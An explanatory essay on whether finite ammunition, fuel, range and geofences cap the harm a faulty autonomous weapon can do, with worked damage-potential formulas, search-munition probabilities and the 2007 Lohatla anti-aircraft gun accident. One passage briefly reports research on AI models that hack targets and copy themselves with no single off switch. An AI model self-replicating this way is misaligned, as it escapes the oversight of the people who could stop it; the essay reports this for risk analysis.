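# Do ammunition, fuel and geofences limit the harm from a malfunctioning autonomous weapon?

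## What is the argument that a faulty weapon can do only limited harm?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. This definition comes from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, quoted in Crootof (2018), and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) defines such weapons in much the same way. People set the target criteria in advance, such as the signal of a certain type of radar, but nobody chooses the particular radar to attack. Such weapons have existed for decades. Wood and colleagues list anti-radar missiles, an anti-tank missile and a long-range missile that can single out one ship from a group.

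Any autonomous weapon can fail. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counts any loss of the intended function as a failure, whether the cause is a coding error, a mistake by the crew, jamming or an enemy decoy. A failed weapon may keep working in an altered way and carry out an unintended engagement, meaning an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack.

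A common argument is that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon can do only limited damage, because it will run out of ammunition or fuel, or reach the edge of the area in which it is allowed to operate. Writers who argue this are often comparing the weapon with a software agent on a computer network, which needs no ammunition or fuel of its own and may be able to copy itself to other machines.

### Who can stop the weapon, and whether it comes back

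In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, sorts weapons by how much control a person has over them. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets a person has chosen or approved. A supervised autonomous weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it; the Aegis air-defence system on American warships can work this way. A fully autonomous weapon operates without anyone able to watch it and step in, usually because there is no communications link.

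How a weapon is controlled determines what can stop a failure. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can withhold the next approval. The supervisor of an Aegis system can halt it if they notice the failure in time. With a fully autonomous weapon, only the weapon's own limits can contain a failure until the mission ends, so the argument that those limits keep harm small matters most for these weapons. A weapon can also switch from one kind of control to another in flight. Wood and colleagues describe a module from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones that lets a drone finish its attack after losing the radio link to its operator.

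It also matters whether the weapon survives its own attack. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles in search of a target and destroys itself in the attack. The Harpy looks for radars. The American Predator drone is a reusable platform, which fires its missiles, flies home and goes out again once a crew has refuelled and rearmed it. People fly the Predator by remote control, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but it shows where a platform's limits come from. According to *Outsourcing War to Machines*, a book on military robots, the Predator's light airframe needs only a small engine and little fuel, but the drone can carry only a very small payload. Its designers later produced the Reaper, which carries far more. The limit is physical, but designers choose it and can raise it.

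Scharre works out what these differences do to a failure. Suppose that one radar seeker, with one fault that makes it mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars, sits in several different weapons:

- HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. It goes wrong only if a wrong object lies within its narrow field of view during that time.
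- The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours over a wide area. It is likelier to come across a wrong target, but it can hit only one.
- A hypothetical drone that asks its controllers before every launch might send one missile astray, after which they could refuse the rest.
- A hypothetical drone that asks nobody could attack one wrong target after another until its missiles were gone. It might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and roam thousands of miles.

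The harm from each of the four is limited, but the limit is much higher for the last than for the others, even though all four have the same seeker and fault.

### Four limits, and what enforces them

Scharre wrote in *Army of None* (2018) that the damage from a failed fully autonomous weapon would be "limited only by" its range, its endurance, its ability to sense targets and its magazine capacity. Sensing is a poor safeguard against such failures. A weapon that cannot find anything to attack is harmless, but a faulty sensor may just as well report targets that are not there. Engineers and commanders can also set a permitted area, which Scharre does not list. The argument can therefore draw on four limits: range, endurance, magazine capacity and the permitted area.

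| Limit | What it caps | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition | The number of attacks | Magazine depth, the total ammunition the weapon carries before someone must reload it (physics) |
| Endurance | The time during which it can attack | The fuel or battery charge on board (physics) |
| Range | The distance at which it can do harm | Fuel, speed and the reach of its munitions (physics), or a shorter distance that someone has programmed (software) |
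| Permitted area | The places it may enter or attack | Usually a geofence, a boundary on a digital map that the machine's program tells it not to cross (software) |

The last column matters most. A software fault cannot refill an empty magazine. A geofence works only while the program runs correctly and has the weapon's correct location, so the fault that caused the weapon to fail may also have disabled the geofence. A designer can use either kind of limit for the same purpose. For example, a small battery or a line of code can stop a drone from flying farther than twenty kilometres, and both work equally well as long as nothing malfunctions.

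Scharre also argues that a software "kill switch" is open to the same bugs, hacking and unexpected interactions as any other software. The crew of an Aegis ship can prevent any missile from launching by cutting the power by hand with a hardware switch, but a fully autonomous weapon has no crew on board to use such a switch.

Operators can also narrow the permitted area without a map, by the way they launch the weapon. Wood and colleagues describe "last mile" autonomy, in which the weapon makes the final choice of target within narrow parameters that people have already set. They distinguish this from full mission autonomy, in which people give the machine a broad goal and it plans its own attack. As a weapon gets closer to full mission autonomy, its operators fix less in advance, and protection depends more on fuel and ammunition alone.

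### The argument in steps

Put as strongly as its defenders could wish, the argument runs like this.

1. A weapon does harm by using up something it carries: a round, a missile, a bomb or, if it is a loitering munition, itself.
2. It can do this only while it has power, and only to targets within its reach.
3. It sets out with a fixed stock of ammunition and fuel, and no error in its software can add to that stock.
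4. It cannot reload, refuel or repair itself. People do this for it, and people who see that it has failed will stop.
5. It cannot make copies of itself.
6. Therefore one failure of one weapon can do no more harm than a single load of ammunition can do within that weapon's reach and running time.
7. A software agent on a network uses up no ammunition, draws its power from whatever machine it runs on, and may be able to copy itself.
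8. Therefore the failure of a software agent has no ceiling of this kind.

The argument can rest on physical limits alone, without the geofence, though a working geofence lowers the maximum harm further. Scharre's point about speed also supports the argument. Missiles take time to fly and undersea robots can move only so fast, so he expects accidents with physical weapons to unfold over minutes and hours, whereas automated exchanges in cyberspace could escalate almost instantly. In a physical accident, people would at least see what was happening and could try to contain it.

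Most steps in the argument are hard to dispute for the weapons that exist today. The weakest is the claim that people will stop resupplying a weapon that has failed, since this depends on people and organisations rather than physics. The argument doesn't need this claim for a Harpy, which never comes back, but it does for a reusable drone. If the drone's crew puts a bad strike down to bad luck, or never learns of it, the drone leaves again with a full load and can do up to the same amount of harm again. The conclusion also applies only to a single weapon, not to a hundred identical weapons with the same fault, and Scharre points out that militaries rarely deploy weapons singly.

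A version of the comparison appears in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018). It reports the results of a workshop that a NATO research group held in Prague in October 2017 on software agents that would patrol friendly military networks and fight off intruders. In a chapter on how to prevent a "killer robot" scenario, Misty Blowers, Hugh Harney and Gregory Wehner tie the risk of harm to impact, which is the unintended harm that the affected system can do, and reach, which is how far that harm extends. For an autonomous weapon, they write, impact is the damage the weapon can cause and reach is its range. The risk is harder to define for a networked device, because the range of potential impact "may extend to every device in the network".

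Kott and colleagues use the weapon as the easy case because an analyst can read both quantities off a data sheet, but they do not conclude that weapons are safe. Their rule is that a system's reach must never exceed what its mission needs, and the ways they recommend to enforce it include mechanical governors on a device's range and restrictions on its resources. They say software boundaries may limit an agent's reach but caution against assuming so, citing Stuxnet, a computer worm that was built for one specific target system but spread beyond it. Their report also includes a proposal to keep the lethal parts of a system physically separate, so that even a rogue software agent could not access them. The report consistently treats limits on a machine as things engineers have to build in, and nobody at the workshop seems to have treated them as a safety margin inherent to weapons.

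### Who makes the argument, and for what purpose

Dubber and Lazar (2025), two researchers at the Australian National University, make the argument most explicitly. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, they write that a weapon outside human control still depends on fuel, ammunition and maintenance and "can only do so much damage" before these give out. A single rogue platform is therefore more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. They add that these constraints do not apply in cyberspace. They want governments and researchers to worry about programs that plan and carry out cyber operations by themselves, and they think military ethicists have focused too narrowly on physical weapons. They use the claim that a weapon's harm is limited to support this conclusion, not to defend autonomous weapons, and they do not quantify that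 harm.

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) singles out cyber-attacks because some forms are difficult to control once they have begun, which makes it hard to meet the legal duty to limit an attack's effects.

The contrast is older than either paper. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) observed that a bomb blows up only once, while one robot can become many. His list of things that might multiply included robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines, all of them physical objects. He distinguished things that copy themselves from things that do not, and hardware could be either. That seems the better distinction. In the steps above, the inability to make copies matters at least as much as the finite magazine, since a weapon that could build more of itself would not stay limited to one load of ammunition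 for long. Scharre notes in *Army of None* that malware can replicate and drones cannot.

Yet Scharre also cites the same limits as a cause for alarm, as does Defense One (2015), an American defence news site. Its article recalls that a US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing the pilots. The operators had physical access to the Patriot and could disable it before it did so again. The article warns that an autonomous system without a person in control could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition or something destroyed it. Running out of ammunition is a bad outcome here, because it means nothing stopped the damage earlier.

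Whether a weapon's limited ammunition is reassuring depends on what the weapon is compared with. Dubber and Lazar compare a faulty weapon with a faulty cyber agent, which can't run out of ammunition, so the limit seems reassuring. Scharre compares an autonomous weapon with a semi-autonomous one, which a person could have stopped after the first wrong shot. By that comparison, a full magazine can do a great deal of harm. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the conclusion from one shouldn't be applied to the other. In particular, the argument that a faulty weapon can do only limited harm doesn't show that a military loses little by removing the person.

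### Finite, small, or smaller than something else

People who say that a faulty weapon can do only limited harm may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

People who say the harm is limited may mean that it is finite. For one weapon that nobody resupplies, this is almost certainly true of direct damage, because its ammunition and fuel are fixed. It may not be true of what the damage sets off, such as a war. But finite harm can still be large. Scharre contrasts an intercontinental bomber that carries 40,000 pounds of ordnance with a small drone armed with a pistol. Both would eventually run out of ammunition, but the bomber could do far more damage first.

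They may mean that the harm is small. To support that claim, they would need numbers for the particular weapon, the place and the likely targets, and a standard for what counts as small. Dubber and Lazar's standard is high. They take their definition of catastrophe from the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. A weapon could kill a crowd of people and still fall far short of that. Calling the harm an "industrial accident" doesn't establish much about its size, since UNIDIR's discussion of how complex technology fails cites the Chernobyl reactor meltdown and the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster.

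Or they may mean that a faulty weapon can do less harm than a software agent could. Whether that is true depends on which weapon and which agent are compared, and either answer leaves open whether the weapon's harm is large or small. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) lists self-replication as only one of six modes of operation for autonomous cyber weapons. Agents that self-replicate are among the more dangerous. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports AI models that break into simple targets and copy themselves there, and warns that agents spreading this way would have no single off switch. But a loaded bomber can plainly do more harm than a program on one isolated computer with nothing dangerous attached to it.

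Dubber and Lazar move from the first claim to the second and then the third within a few sentences, and a reader can easily miss the shifts. The evidence that the harm is finite is very good, but it does not support the other two claims, which have to be argued separately for each weapon.

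## How is the most harm that one faulty weapon can do worked out?

In 2016 Scharre set out which numbers determine a weapon's "damage potential", the damage a failing system could do before someone corrects it or it stops by itself. He treats this separately from the probability that the system fails. A weapon that almost never fails can still have a very high damage potential, and better testing makes failures rarer without reducing the damage each one could do.

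### Five factors

Working out damage potential starts with what Scharre calls inherent hazard, the harm that follows if the machine does its task wrongly. This hazard depends on the task and the surroundings. A self-driving car's inherent hazard is low on a closed track and high in a crowded street. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs has a higher inherent hazard than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks or radars.

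The time from failure to correction depends mostly on how people control the weapon. If a weapon attacks on its own under supervision, the supervisor needs time to notice the failure, understand it and get a command through. With a fully autonomous weapon, people may learn what happened only when the mission is over. Scharre compares this to a household thermostat, whose owner finds out whether it worked after coming home.

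Speed of engagement determines how much a weapon can do in that time. Scharre again uses the example of a self-driving car, where a steering wheel and brake help an attentive person at low speed but give an inattentive person at highway speed in dense traffic only "the illusion of control". The remaining two factors are magazine depth and geographic reach.

### A simple formula

Scharre lists these factors without combining them. The formula below is a simplification of his account, not something he wrote. It counts the wrong attacks first and then multiplies by the harm that each one does:

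*N* = the smallest of *M*, *r* × (the shorter of *E* and *C*), and *F*

*H* = *N* × *h*

- *N* is the largest number of wrong attacks, and *H* is the most direct harm they can do.
- *M* is the number of rounds the weapon carries.
- *r* is the rate at which it finds and attacks wrong targets.
- *E* is its endurance, and *C* is the time from failure to correction.
- *F* is the number of false targets within its reach, meaning friendly, civilian or other objects that the faulty weapon would attack.
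- *h* is the harm per attack.

The formula takes the smallest of the three numbers because a weapon stops when it runs out of ammunition, time or things to attack.

The calculation assumes that each attack uses one round, that the weapon attacks each false target once, and that the failure begins at launch. Failure at launch is the worst case because a weapon that fails halfway through its flight has less fuel left. Harm per attack varies a great deal, so a true maximum requires setting *h* to the harm from the worst plausible attack.

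Suppose a drone carries four missiles and enough fuel for eight hours. Its faulty sensor comes across a false target every 30 minutes, and 20 false targets are within its reach. If its operators correct it after an hour, it will have made two wrong attacks. If nobody corrects it, it has time for sixteen but makes only four, because it has only four missiles. It fires the last one two hours after the failure began, so the remaining six hours of fuel don't lead to any more attacks.

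Changing one or two of the numbers at a time shows which of them matter:

| Case | Rounds carried | Rate × time | False targets within reach | Wrong attacks at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected after one hour | 4 | 2 an hour × 1 hour = 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Never corrected | 4 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Never corrected, fuel for 24 hours | 4 | 2 × 24 = 48 | 20 | 4 |
| Never corrected, 12 missiles | 12 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 20 | 12 |
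| Never corrected, 12 missiles, few false targets | 12 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Corrected after one hour, a false target every five minutes | 4 | 12 × 1 = 12 | 20 | 4 |

Tripling this drone's missiles triples the number of wrong attacks, but tripling its fuel makes no difference. In the last case, the operators correct the drone as quickly as in the first, but this prevents no attacks because the drone ran out of missiles after 20 minutes and the correction came 40 minutes later.

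The table assumes that false targets appear at regular intervals. If they instead appear at random, at an average of two an hour, the drone has about a one in three chance of making more than two wrong attacks in an hour, and about a one in seven chance of firing all four missiles. The figure of two for a drone that people correct after an hour is therefore only an average, and bad luck can raise the number of wrong attacks to four, but no higher, because the drone then has no missiles left.

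The number of false targets is one of the less certain numbers in the formula, because it depends on the place and on the fault, which nobody knows in advance. An analyst who wants a limit that doesn't depend on good judgement or luck has to assume that no correction comes and that false targets are plentiful. The limit is then the amount of ammunition the weapon carries or, for a weapon that attacks slowly, the number of attacks it can make within its endurance.

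### Which limit stops each of Scharre's four weapons

The same method applies to Scharre's four radar-hunting weapons with their shared faulty seeker.

| Weapon | Rounds carried | Time in which it can go wrong | What stops it | Wrong attacks at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | 1 | About four and a half minutes | Few or no false targets in its view, and in any case its single warhead | 1 |
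| Harpy loitering munition | 1 | More than two and a half hours | Its single warhead | 1 |
| Drone that asks before each launch | Several | Until its controllers refuse a request | Correction by a person | 1, if they notice after the first |
| Fully autonomous drone | Several | 8 to 24 hours | An empty magazine | All it carries |

A HARM can fly more than 30 miles, according to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *AGM-88 HARM*. But its narrow view and short flight mean it can find a wrong target only in a much smaller area than that range suggests. The crew launches it at a known or likely radar, so someone has also considered that particular site, including how close it is to civilians. Scharre points out that people who launch a Harpy can make this judgement only in general, about radars across a wide area.

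The formula gives a maximum of one wrong attack for the Harpy, the same as for the HARM. Scharre still rates the Harpy's damage potential as higher, even with a warhead of the same size, because it is more likely to encounter a wrong target. The formula does not capture this difference because it gives only the maximum, not the chance of reaching it. Operators who see a Harpy go wrong can stop launching more, but Scharre warns that they may be unable to recall those already in the air.

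Operators narrow the Harpy's search before launch. According to CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, the munition attacks only within an area and a range of radio frequencies that a person has selected. If those settings work, they reduce the number of false targets. But they are part of the weapon's programming, so they give less assurance than the single warhead.

The most harm that a drone needing approval for each launch can do depends on what its controllers can see. Scharre imagines the drone sending an image of the target and its surroundings, so a controller who recognises a civilian radar can refuse even the first launch. If the drone sent only its mistaken conclusion that it had found an enemy radar, the controller might approve one wrong target after another, and the drone could fire its full magazine. In arguing for human approval, Scharre assumes that the person has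 enough information to make a real decision.

The fully autonomous drone has no comparable restraint, and it can also cause trouble without firing. Scharre credits John Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher, with comparing a weapon that no longer obeys commands to a mad guard dog. Everyone may have to keep clear of it, as they would of a minefield. The formula gives zero harm if the drone never fires, but a drone with fuel for 24 hours would disrupt operations for much longer than one with fuel for two hours.

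### Why a longer search makes a wrong attack likelier

Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology, a US military graduate school, have worked out the mathematics of search munitions that pick their own targets. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007) explains that this work was needed because militaries had traditionally rated a munition by its probability of killing a target. That figure leaves out how hard it is to find the target across tens of square kilometres, and the possibility that the munition attacks something else on the way.

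Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, models a munition with one warhead that searches an area containing objects that might fool it. These objects lie scattered at random. Multiplying their density by the chance that the seeker mistakes any one of them for a target gives α, the expected number of false attacks per square kilometre. The chance of searching an area *A* without a wrong attack is then

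*e*^(−α*A*)

The chance of a wrong attack is 1 − e^(−αA), where α is the rate of false attacks per square kilometre and A is the area searched in square kilometres. If α is 0.01, or one false attack per 100 square kilometres, a munition that searches 50 square kilometres has a 39% chance of attacking the wrong thing. The chance rises to 63% at 100 square kilometres and 86% at 200, though the munition has the same warhead and can make only one attack in each case.

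Jacques says α matters most to whether such a munition succeeds, since every munition that hits a false target is no longer available for the real one. He also points out that α depends on the target and its surroundings as well as the weapon. A munition looking for a missile launcher in a desert will make far fewer mistakes than one looking for a command van near a highway intersection. A buyer can therefore learn from a data sheet how many warheads the weapon has, but not how likely it is to use one on the wrong thing.

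Search time affects the calculation through the size of the area searched. In *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) calculate this area as the width of the strip that the sensor covers, times the munition's speed, times the flight time. At a given speed and width, doubling the time doubles the area.

This matters for the Harpy because published figures for its endurance differ so much. Scharre's figure was more than two and a half hours, while CEPA and Palladyne AI's product page, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, both give up to nine. Suppose, for illustration, that a faulty seeker would lead to one wrong attack per ten hours of searching on average. The chance of a wrong attack would be less than 1% for a weapon that searched for four and a half minutes, 22% for two and a half hours and 59% for nine hours,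 though in each case the weapon could still make at most one attack.

This calculation leaves out real targets. A munition that finds an enemy radar early destroys itself in the attack and cannot go on to hit a false target. Kish and colleagues include that possibility. In one of their examples, a munition searches for a single real target in an area that contains 25 false ones on average. Its designers can make the seeker stricter or more lenient. The setting that gives the best chance of hitting the real target, about 54%, also gives a 32% chance of hitting a false one, even though the seeker mistakes only about one false target in forty for a real one. If the designers require the chance of a wrong attack to stay below 20%, the chance of hitting the real target falls to 48%.

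Those figures are for a seeker that works as intended. If a fault made the seeker accept every object it came across, the chance of a wrong attack would be 96% by the same equations. Such a fault can greatly raise the chance of error without changing the maximum number of attacks.

If a weapon carries more than one warhead, a longer search can increase both the chance of a wrong attack and the number of wrong attacks. At the same illustrative rate of one wrong attack per ten hours, a drone with several missiles that searched for 24 hours would have a 91% chance of at least one wrong attack and a 69% chance of at least two. *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (Kish, 2005) also plots how results change with the number of warheads, so that decision-makers can weigh the trade-offs in designing or operating such vehicles.

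### Why militaries want higher limits

Militaries want long endurance because targets hide. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) advertises that customers can launch its Harpy without knowing where the target is. Boaz Levy, an IAI executive, told Janes, a defence publisher, that the company designed the smaller Mini Harpy for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. A munition already circling overhead can strike such a target during those few seconds. However, longer flights also give a faulty seeker more time to find a wrong target.

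Buyers also want a larger magazine, because an aircraft that carries more missiles can attack more targets before it has to return. The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside its fighters, partly to give the formation more weapons (Newdick, 2026, *Turkish Kizilelma Fighter Drone Declared Operational*). Largely the same figures make a weapon worth buying and raise its damage potential, so a designer who lowered them for safety would be selling a less useful weapon.

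Most of the recent figures are higher than those of the weapons Scharre compared, at least for range. Singsit's *Vector unveils BOMBARD 1,100km-range jet-powered strike drone* (2026) gives the stated range of an American drone as 1,100 kilometres. Airforce Technology's *Disruptor Loitering Munition, US* (2026) lists an endurance of more than 14 hours for an American loitering munition. IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) advertises "longer range and extended loitering capability" for the full-sized HARPY, but gives no numbers. Designers do not always increase every figure, however. IAI's brochure *Mini HARPY* (2025) lists an endurance of one hour, half of the 120 minutes that Janes had reported earlier. It also lists a seven-kilogram warhead, a person in the loop and the ability to abort an attack.

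Turkey's reusable Kizilelma aircraft entered service in November 2026. Two months earlier, the Californian company Swarm Aero unveiled the Gamera, a reusable aircraft with a much longer range (Terrill, 2026, *Drone maker unveils ‘low-cost’ alternative to MQ-9 Reaper*).

| Weapon | Payload | Endurance | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini Harpy | 7 kg warhead | 1 hour | 100 km | IAI |
| Disruptor | One attack | Over 14 hours | Up to 1,400 km | Airforce Technology |
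| BOMBARD | Not given | Not given | 1,100 km | Singsit |
| Kizilelma | About 3,000 lb (1,360 kg) | Over 3 hours | Typical mission radius of 500 nautical miles (930 km) | Newdick |
| Gamera (design) | Over 2,800 lb (1,270 kg) | Not given | 9,000 nautical miles (16,700 km) | Terrill |

The figures in the table come from manufacturers or from reports, and not all of the weapons are autonomous. Newdick writes that it remains unclear to what extent the Kizilelma can find and attack hostile aircraft by itself. The table shows how high the physical limits on harm would be if such aircraft operated without human approval.

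Magazine depth can be estimated from payload. A HARM weighs 800 pounds, so by weight alone the Kizilelma or the Gamera could carry three missiles of that size. If the missiles weighed 100 pounds each, the Gamera could carry 28. The designer's choice of missile therefore changes the maximum number of wrong attacks ninefold, though each smaller missile would presumably do less harm. Swarm Aero has chosen large weapons for the Gamera, which it describes as the first drone built for bomber-class munitions such as long-range cruise missiles. The range of those missiles adds to that of the aircraft.

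The area a weapon can search depends on its speed as well as its endurance. The Kizilelma can fly for three hours, compared with the 8 to 24 that Scharre assumed for his autonomous drone, but it is a jet that cruises at six-tenths of the speed of sound. A slow propeller aircraft would need much longer to cover the same area, so the Kizilelma's short endurance is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

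The American jets started out as air-to-air weapons, but their makers are now adding ground attack too. Anduril has checked that various air-to-ground munitions fit its YFQ-44A (D'Urso, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions*). General Atomics plans live-fire tests in 2027 of a ground-attack version of its own jet (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics Developing Strike-Recon Flying Wing Called NextGen That Uses Hybrid-Electric Propulsion*). There are usually far more objects on the ground than in the air for a sensor to mistake for a target, so if these aircraft ever chose ground targets without approval, a faulty one would seldom stop for lack of false targets. Terrill adds that the US Air Force wants aircraft it can buy cheaply and in large numbers. That would raise what Scharre calls aggregate damage potential, the combined damage potential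 of all weapons of one type operating at the same time.

Longer range also makes faults harder to find before a weapon enters service. HARM's successor, the AARGM-ER, has a new rocket motor for greater range and a second seeker that can find a radar site after the radar has shut down. Most test ranges cannot accommodate the missile's range and advanced features together with the realistic targets it has to face, according to *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. For some shots, the Navy had to fire from one test range into another. Only one of three test firings in the 2025 fiscal year succeeded, and range safety staff ended one of the other two after the missile had left the aircraft. The Navy then paused purchases until the missile passes its tests, according to TWZ's *Navy Still Pushing To Field New AARGM-ER Radar-Busting Missile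 This Year*.

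## What does the runaway gun show?

Soldiers use the term "runaway gun" for a machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner lets go of the trigger. It behaves as the argument about limits assumes, firing until its ammunition is gone. In *Army of None*, Scharre uses the runaway gun as an analogy for a failed autonomous weapon and illustrates it with two accidents.

### How a machine gun runs away

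The American M249 is a light machine gun that fires from an open bolt, which means that the bolt sits at the rear of the gun until the gunner pulls the trigger. A small metal part called the sear holds it there by catching in a notch on the piston that drives the bolt. *FM 3-22.68* (2006), a US Army field manual, sets out the firing cycle in detail. In outline:

1. The gunner pulls the trigger, which lowers the sear out of the notch.
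2. A spring drives the piston and bolt forward. The bolt pushes a round from the belt into the chamber, and the firing pin strikes it.
3. Gas from the shot drives the piston and bolt back. The gun ejects the empty case and moves the next round into place.
4. If the gunner is still holding the trigger, the cycle repeats. If not, the sear catches the notch again and the gun stops.

After the first round fires, the gun powers each following shot itself, and only the sear can interrupt the firing. The sear may fail to do this if it is worn, broken or stuck, or if the notch is worn. The field manual also lists carbon deposits and short recoil as causes. In short recoil, the piston does not travel back as far as it should, so the sear may not catch it.

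A gunner cannot repair a sear while the gun is firing, but can cut off the ammunition. The M249's belt is made of separate links that come apart. *TM 9-1005-201-23&P*, a maintenance manual for the gun, says to break the belt while keeping the weapon pointed in a safe direction. *Immediate Action*, a US Navy training text, says the gunner's main job is to keep the gun on target, and that the gunner or an assistant may be able to stop it by twisting or breaking the belt. A gunner who is advancing on the enemy with the ammunition attached to the gun keeps advancing, with the gun on target, until it is empty, so the drill then relies only on the ammunition running out.

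Afterwards, the gunner takes the gun apart and checks the sear and its notch for wear. The U.S. Army's *Operator's Manual, Machine Gun, 5.56mm, M249* (1991) forbids soldiers to reload a runaway weapon until someone has repaired it. The argument for limited harm likewise depends on people to stop resupplying a weapon that has failed.

The first accident Scharre describes happened at an outpost in northeastern Afghanistan where he was based as a soldier. He was on patrol that night and heard about it from others. An M249 gunner began taking his weapon apart without unloading it, and when he removed the pistol grip, the sear came out too. The bolt flew forward and fired a round, and with no sear in place the gun kept firing across the outpost until someone broke the ammunition belt. The bullets left a line of holes in the far wall, but nobody died. The sear had not worn out in this case, and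 the operator's manual contains a warning against this mistake.

### Lohatla, 12 October 2007

The other, far worse accident happened during an annual exercise at the South African Army's training centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. It involved an Oerlikon Mark 5, a computerised anti-aircraft gun with two 35 mm barrels that fire explosive shells.

The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament the official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). He said that eight of these guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart and all facing the same way, each with a crew of four. They were firing at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away, and it was this battery's first day using live ammunition. The crews had set the guns to manual mode, in which they aimed each gun and then clamped its barrels in position. In the other mode, "electric", the barrels move freely within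 safety boundaries that the crew has entered into the computer.

The gun at the right-hand end of the line jammed. Technicians repaired it while the others went on firing, which Lekota described as normal drill. When its crew started firing again, the gun swung all the way to the left, pointing along the row of guns, and one barrel fired a burst of 15 to 20 shells. The shells killed nine soldiers and injured 15, with casualties at every gun to the left. The eight crews had 32 members in all, so the 24 casualties equalled three-quarters of that number.

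The first newspaper story, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), gave a very different account. It reported that a female officer had gone forward to help clear the jam when a shell went off by accident and set off other ammunition. The gun then swung through a full circle and fired hundreds of shells until its two 250-round magazines were empty. The officer risked her life trying to shut it down but failed, and the reporters blamed her failure on a "computer gremlin". They did not know her name or whether she had survived. Scharre also praises her attempt, but Lekota's statement does not mention her.

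Accounts differ even on the date and the number of injured. Some later ones date the accident to 13 October, but that is when the first newspaper stories appeared. Hosken and colleagues reported 11 injured, and Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reported 14. The most credible figure is 15, because an army spokesman gave it on the day, according to Mail & Guardian's *Nine soldiers killed in shooting accident* (2007), and Lekota repeated it.

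The length of the burst is harder to settle. Lekota's published statement gives 15 to 20 shots in "under a second", but Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quotes him as telling parliament that they took one-eighth of a second. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports eight shells in two seconds. None of these accounts fits a single barrel firing 550 rounds a minute, or about nine a second. That barrel could fire only one shell in an eighth of a second. It would need a little under a second to fire eight shells, which matches the duration in Lekota's statement, and about two seconds to fire 15 to 20, which matches Engelbrecht's. Both barrels may have fired, in which case 15 to 20 shells would have taken about a second.

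On any of these readings, the burst lasted only a second or two. Lekota said each magazine could hold 137 rounds, so a fully loaded gun would have held 274, and it did all this harm with no more than about 7% of them. His version is more plausible than the one in which the gun emptied itself, partly because he had four days to gather facts and the reporters had less than one. But it makes the reporters' account of the officer harder to accept. Nobody could have walked up to the gun and tried to shut it down within two seconds, though she may have been working on the jam just before it fired.

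### What the inquiry found

In January 2008, Lekota announced the findings of a military board of inquiry. The board concluded that a link had broken between a selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side (Semono, *Lekota*, 2008). South Africa had 48 of these guns, in service since 1991, and the board found sheared pins in ten of them. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it or explained what maintenance the pins needed. The army took the guns out of service. The board recommended that the army inspect and maintain them before using them for training, and that they be redesigned and put through new acceptance tests.

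The police also found a mechanical fault and no sign of negligence, but not everyone was satisfied. Richard Young, an engineer who ran a defence company, told Engelbrecht that the guns had apparently lacked end-stops, which would have blocked any swing outside a set arc and cut the power to the mounting. Soon after the accident he had also suspected the software. He told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s, eventually knocking down the steel poles put up to restrain it. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition politician, asked why the gun's static safety pins had not held, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*. He was still demanding the full report under a later minister. The ministry had thought it was unlikely to release the whole document, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008),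 so outsiders had little way to check the board's reasoning.

Scharre agrees with the board. He rejects press reports of a "robo-cannon rampage" and writes that the gun was not an autonomous weapon, that the fault was probably mechanical, and that the gun's turn towards other soldiers was probably bad luck. The manual setting supports his view because the crew had aimed the gun themselves and its computer was not choosing targets.

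However, the published findings explain why the gun turned, but not why it fired. They mention no fault in the sear or any other part of the firing mechanism, and Lekota's account suggests that the crew had already resumed firing when the gun swung round. If so, the crew intended the gun to fire but it pointed the wrong way, so it was not a runaway gun in the strict sense. That arguably makes it a closer match for an autonomous weapon, whose most worrying failure is to attack the wrong target while its firing mechanism works.

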